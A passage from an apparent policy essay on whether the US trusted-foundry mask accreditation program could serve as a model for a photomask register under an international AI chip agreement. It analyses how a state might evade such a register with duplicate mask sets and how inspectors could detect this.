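| Duplicate and scrapped plates count | Probably, for trusted jobs, but there is no public rule |
| Foreign inspectors can see the records | No: the program restricts access |
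| The scheme covers leading-edge chips | No: the finest accredited process on public record is 12 nanometres |
| Evasion carries a penalty | Weakly: a supplier can lose its accreditation and its contracts |

The DoD could manage with the two mask shops it had in 2016 because a buyer needs only one good one. A register, however, fails if even one capable shop stays outside it, because anyone who wanted secret masks would go there. Many of the masks for advanced AI chips probably come from the chip makers' own shops, which have little reason to volunteer. Member countries would therefore have to require registration by law. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States applied to private companies through a 1998 law.

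A legal duty would not reveal a mask shop that a government had built in secret. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three, the IAEA learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. A mask register would probably also depend on intelligence agencies to find secret mask shops.

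Tying plates to designs is partly record-keeping, which accredited suppliers already do for their customers. Deciding whether a declared design is an AI chip is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine designs under strict security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that foundries can see much of a chip's design and that experts could infer its performance from the design or by taking a finished chip apart. But software can't yet do all of this work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues say that checking a scanned chip layout against the code that describes the circuit still needs research.

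The draft treaty has a stricter rule for scrap than anything DMEA has published. It treats broken and surplus AI chips as working chips until inspectors have certified their destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. If a register applied this rule to masks, a mask shop would have to keep its rejected plates until an inspector could watch someone destroy them. The plates are small, so storing them would cost little, but the shop would have to guard them.

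The need for openness is the hardest to reconcile with the program, which keeps foreign citizens and people without clearances away from sensitive designs. Shavit describes a compromise for AI developers who don't want to reveal their training records. They would first give inspectors only a hash of each record, then show them the record inside a computing facility that both sides trust.

A mask shop could do something similar by registering a hash of the data file for each plate when it writes the plate. An inspector could later choose plates at random, confirm that each file still matches its hash, and watch a machine compare the plate with the file. The inspector would leave without a copy of the design. This would show that the plate was the one the shop had registered, but someone would still have to examine the design to learn what kind of chip the plate was for.

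The program also lacks experience with the plants that matter most for AI. According to the treaty notes, most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which is far more advanced than the 12-nanometre limit of known accreditations. An AI agreement would need inspection methods designed for highly automated plants, but not many inspectors, since Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below.

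A mask shop that earns most of its money from commercial customers would lose little if DMEA removed it from the list. Theft and leaks can bring criminal charges, but those charges punish people who act against the government's wishes. Under the draft treaty, other members could respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and eventually act to disrupt the offender's AI development. Baker and colleagues write that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself.

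### When the government may be the one cheating

In a trusted job, the DoD, the contractor and the foundry all want to keep the masks under control. If a mask disappeared, the contractor could lose its design and the foundry could lose its customers. The program, including its clearances, protects all three parties against outsiders and disloyal employees.

Under an AI agreement, the supplier's own government might itself break the rules. Aarne and Petrie write that the main attackers a monitoring system must withstand are the participating states themselves. According to Baker, for example, Iraq and Yugoslavia both planned to divert nuclear material that was under IAEA safeguards, though neither did so.

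A government that wanted secret AI chips could order a plant to make them, and cleared employees would be the obvious people to do the work. The trusted flow would also help hide the work, since it has separate files, a short list of approved staff and a legal reason to keep foreigners out. If staff told an inspector that a locked cabinet of masks was for a classified radar chip, the inspector would have no way to check.

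An agreement would therefore have to settle how to treat military chips. If it exempted them all, any country could use the exemption to hide an AI chip. Defence ministries are unlikely to accept including them all, because that would reveal something about their weapons to rivals.

A better rule might exempt masks for older processes, which can't produce competitive AI chips. Inspectors could confirm the process from the size of the features on the mask without learning what the circuit does. Much of the DoD's trusted work uses these older processes, so it would stay secret. GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre line would be harder to deal with, because a chip made there could be either a sensitive military part or a usable, if outdated, AI processor.

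The difference in motives also changes where inspectors should concentrate. Coleman's panel saw a low risk in mask and wafer fabrication, but that depended on the plant's operators being honest. The panel also found that the DoD had the least influence over these steps, and international inspectors would have even less because they would not be paying customers.

### A second mask set from approved data

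Suppose an agreement lets a plant make 1,000 wafers of one AI chip a month. Inspectors have approved the design and registered a set of 70 masks. The plant orders a second set from the same data, installs it in another building and prints 200 extra wafers a month. If each wafer yields 50 working chips, the plant gains 10,000 undeclared chips a month.

Inspectors might not find the undeclared chips later. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. If the undeclared chips used about as much power as an H100, their owner could keep each site below 10 megawatts by splitting a month's output between two sites.

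Checking the design would not expose the second set, because its plates match the approved data. Locking the machines to the approved design would fail for the same reason. Plants can also have honest reasons to order duplicates, such as replacing a worn plate. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on counting plates.

An accredited mask shop and foundry would probably keep the records below.

| Record | Trace of the second set | Who normally sees it | How someone could falsify it |
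|---|---|---|---|
| Mask order | 70 more plates from the same data | Foundry and mask shop | Describe them as replacements |
| Writing log | 140 plates instead of 70 | Mask shop | Leave out the second set |
| Stock of blanks | 70 more blanks used | Mask shop | Buy blanks secretly or report them broken |
| Delivery certificate | A second shipment | Foundry and mask shop | Relabel the shipment or issue no certificate |
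| Mask storage log | Two sets at the plant | Foundry | Keep the second set off the log |
| Printing log | 1,200 wafers a month instead of 1,000 | Foundry, and the customer if the foundry agrees | Record 200 wafers as another product |

DMEA's assessors could presumably ask for any of these during a review. In an ordinary trusted job, the plant would struggle to keep up the deception. An independent mask shop has no reason to lie, so its log would show 140 plates while the foundry's storage log showed 70. The customer would have a strong reason to compare the two, because it doesn't want anyone making unauthorised copies of its chip.

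Those safeguards could all fail under an AI agreement. The customer might be part of the scheme. If the plant had its own mask shop, one company would write both logs and could make them match. The government could also tell its accrediting agency not to look. Only foreign inspectors would have a reason to find the second set, but the accredited flow gives them no right to see any of the records.

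Inspectors would also need evidence that doesn't come from the plant. To detect plants that under-report their output, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, checking purchases of materials, and monitoring everything that leaves the site. A similar instrument could record how long each mask writer runs. If a plate takes ten hours to write, the second set of 70 plates would add 700 hours, or about a month of continuous work for one machine. The mask shop would struggle to hide that unless it had a machine the inspectors didn't know about.

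Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point to the tamper-evident seals that the IAEA puts on containers of nuclear material. Inspectors could seal the boxes that hold registered masks, but seals can't help them find a mask that was never registered.

Random checks could help find unregistered plates. If inspectors check a share *p* of all items, and *n* of them are illicit, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie use this calculation for finished devices, where checking one in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. A mask set contains far fewer items, so the same rate of checking gives only about a 7 per cent chance of catching at least one of 70 unregistered plates. To reach 90 per cent, inspectors would have to check about 3.2 per cent of the plates, or roughly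 650 in a store of 20,000.

Inspectors could manage to read 650 serial numbers, but they would find a second set of masks only if it were somewhere they can go. The plant could also give each duplicate the same serial number as the original. Inspectors would then have to see the original and the duplicate at the same time, or put a mark on each registered mask that the plant couldn't reproduce.

Employees might report the scheme, since it needs help from people in mask making, printing and packaging. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Cleared staff may be especially reluctant to report their own government to foreigners.

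The register would work better against this evasion if inspectors approved each plate as well as each design, and issued a serial number before the shop wrote the plate. Even then, the plant could skip the second set and print the extra 200 wafers with the registered masks. The mask records would not change, except that the plates might wear out sooner. A mask register is therefore better at exposing undeclared designs than undeclared production runs. To detect those runs, inspectors would also need an independent count of wafers.

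### How useful a precedent is it?

The best argument for a mask register to be drawn from the program is that commercial plants have let outside assessors examine them for about two decades and have stayed in business. GlobalFoundries runs trusted and ordinary work in the same plants, so a company doesn't necessarily need a separate factory for controlled jobs. Photronics' accreditation in Texas shows that a commercial mask shop can accept such checks too. A chip company that claimed it was impractical to allow any outside examination of its mask handling would have to explain why these plants have managed it.

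The accredited sites in Canada and Australia show that DMEA could extend the arrangement across borders, most likely with help from the local governments. An international body could also accredit mask data parsing and mask manufacturing separately, as DMEA does. It could begin by asking each company where its masks come from, as DMEA did in its 2026 notice to foundries.

However, all of these companies joined voluntarily, the foreign ones were in allied countries, and the assessors came from a government that might buy from them. The most advanced chip makers mostly stayed out, even though joining could have brought them military work. If they didn't think that work was worth the trouble, they are unlikely to welcome inspectors from a rival country who offer no business.

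It is also unclear how well the program's controls work, since there is no public case of its custody rules exposing a missing or duplicate plate. Aarne and Petrie recommend that an international scheme regularly invite teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat its production controls, and reward those that succeed. There is no public sign that DMEA has tested accredited mask shops this way.

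Arms control offers better examples of inspection between rivals. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Baker found no case in which a state had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. These inspectors had rights of access that DMEA has never needed, but they were counting missiles or measuring uranium and didn't need to tell a mask from an identical copy.

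The program's suppliers have experience handling masks, which those inspectors lack, so an accredited mask shop would be a good place for a trial. The shop could write a few extra plates without registering them, and foreign inspectors could try to find them. Using an unclassified design on an older process would avoid most of the secrecy problems. The trial would give the first public evidence of whether mask records can expose a supplier that tries to deceive.
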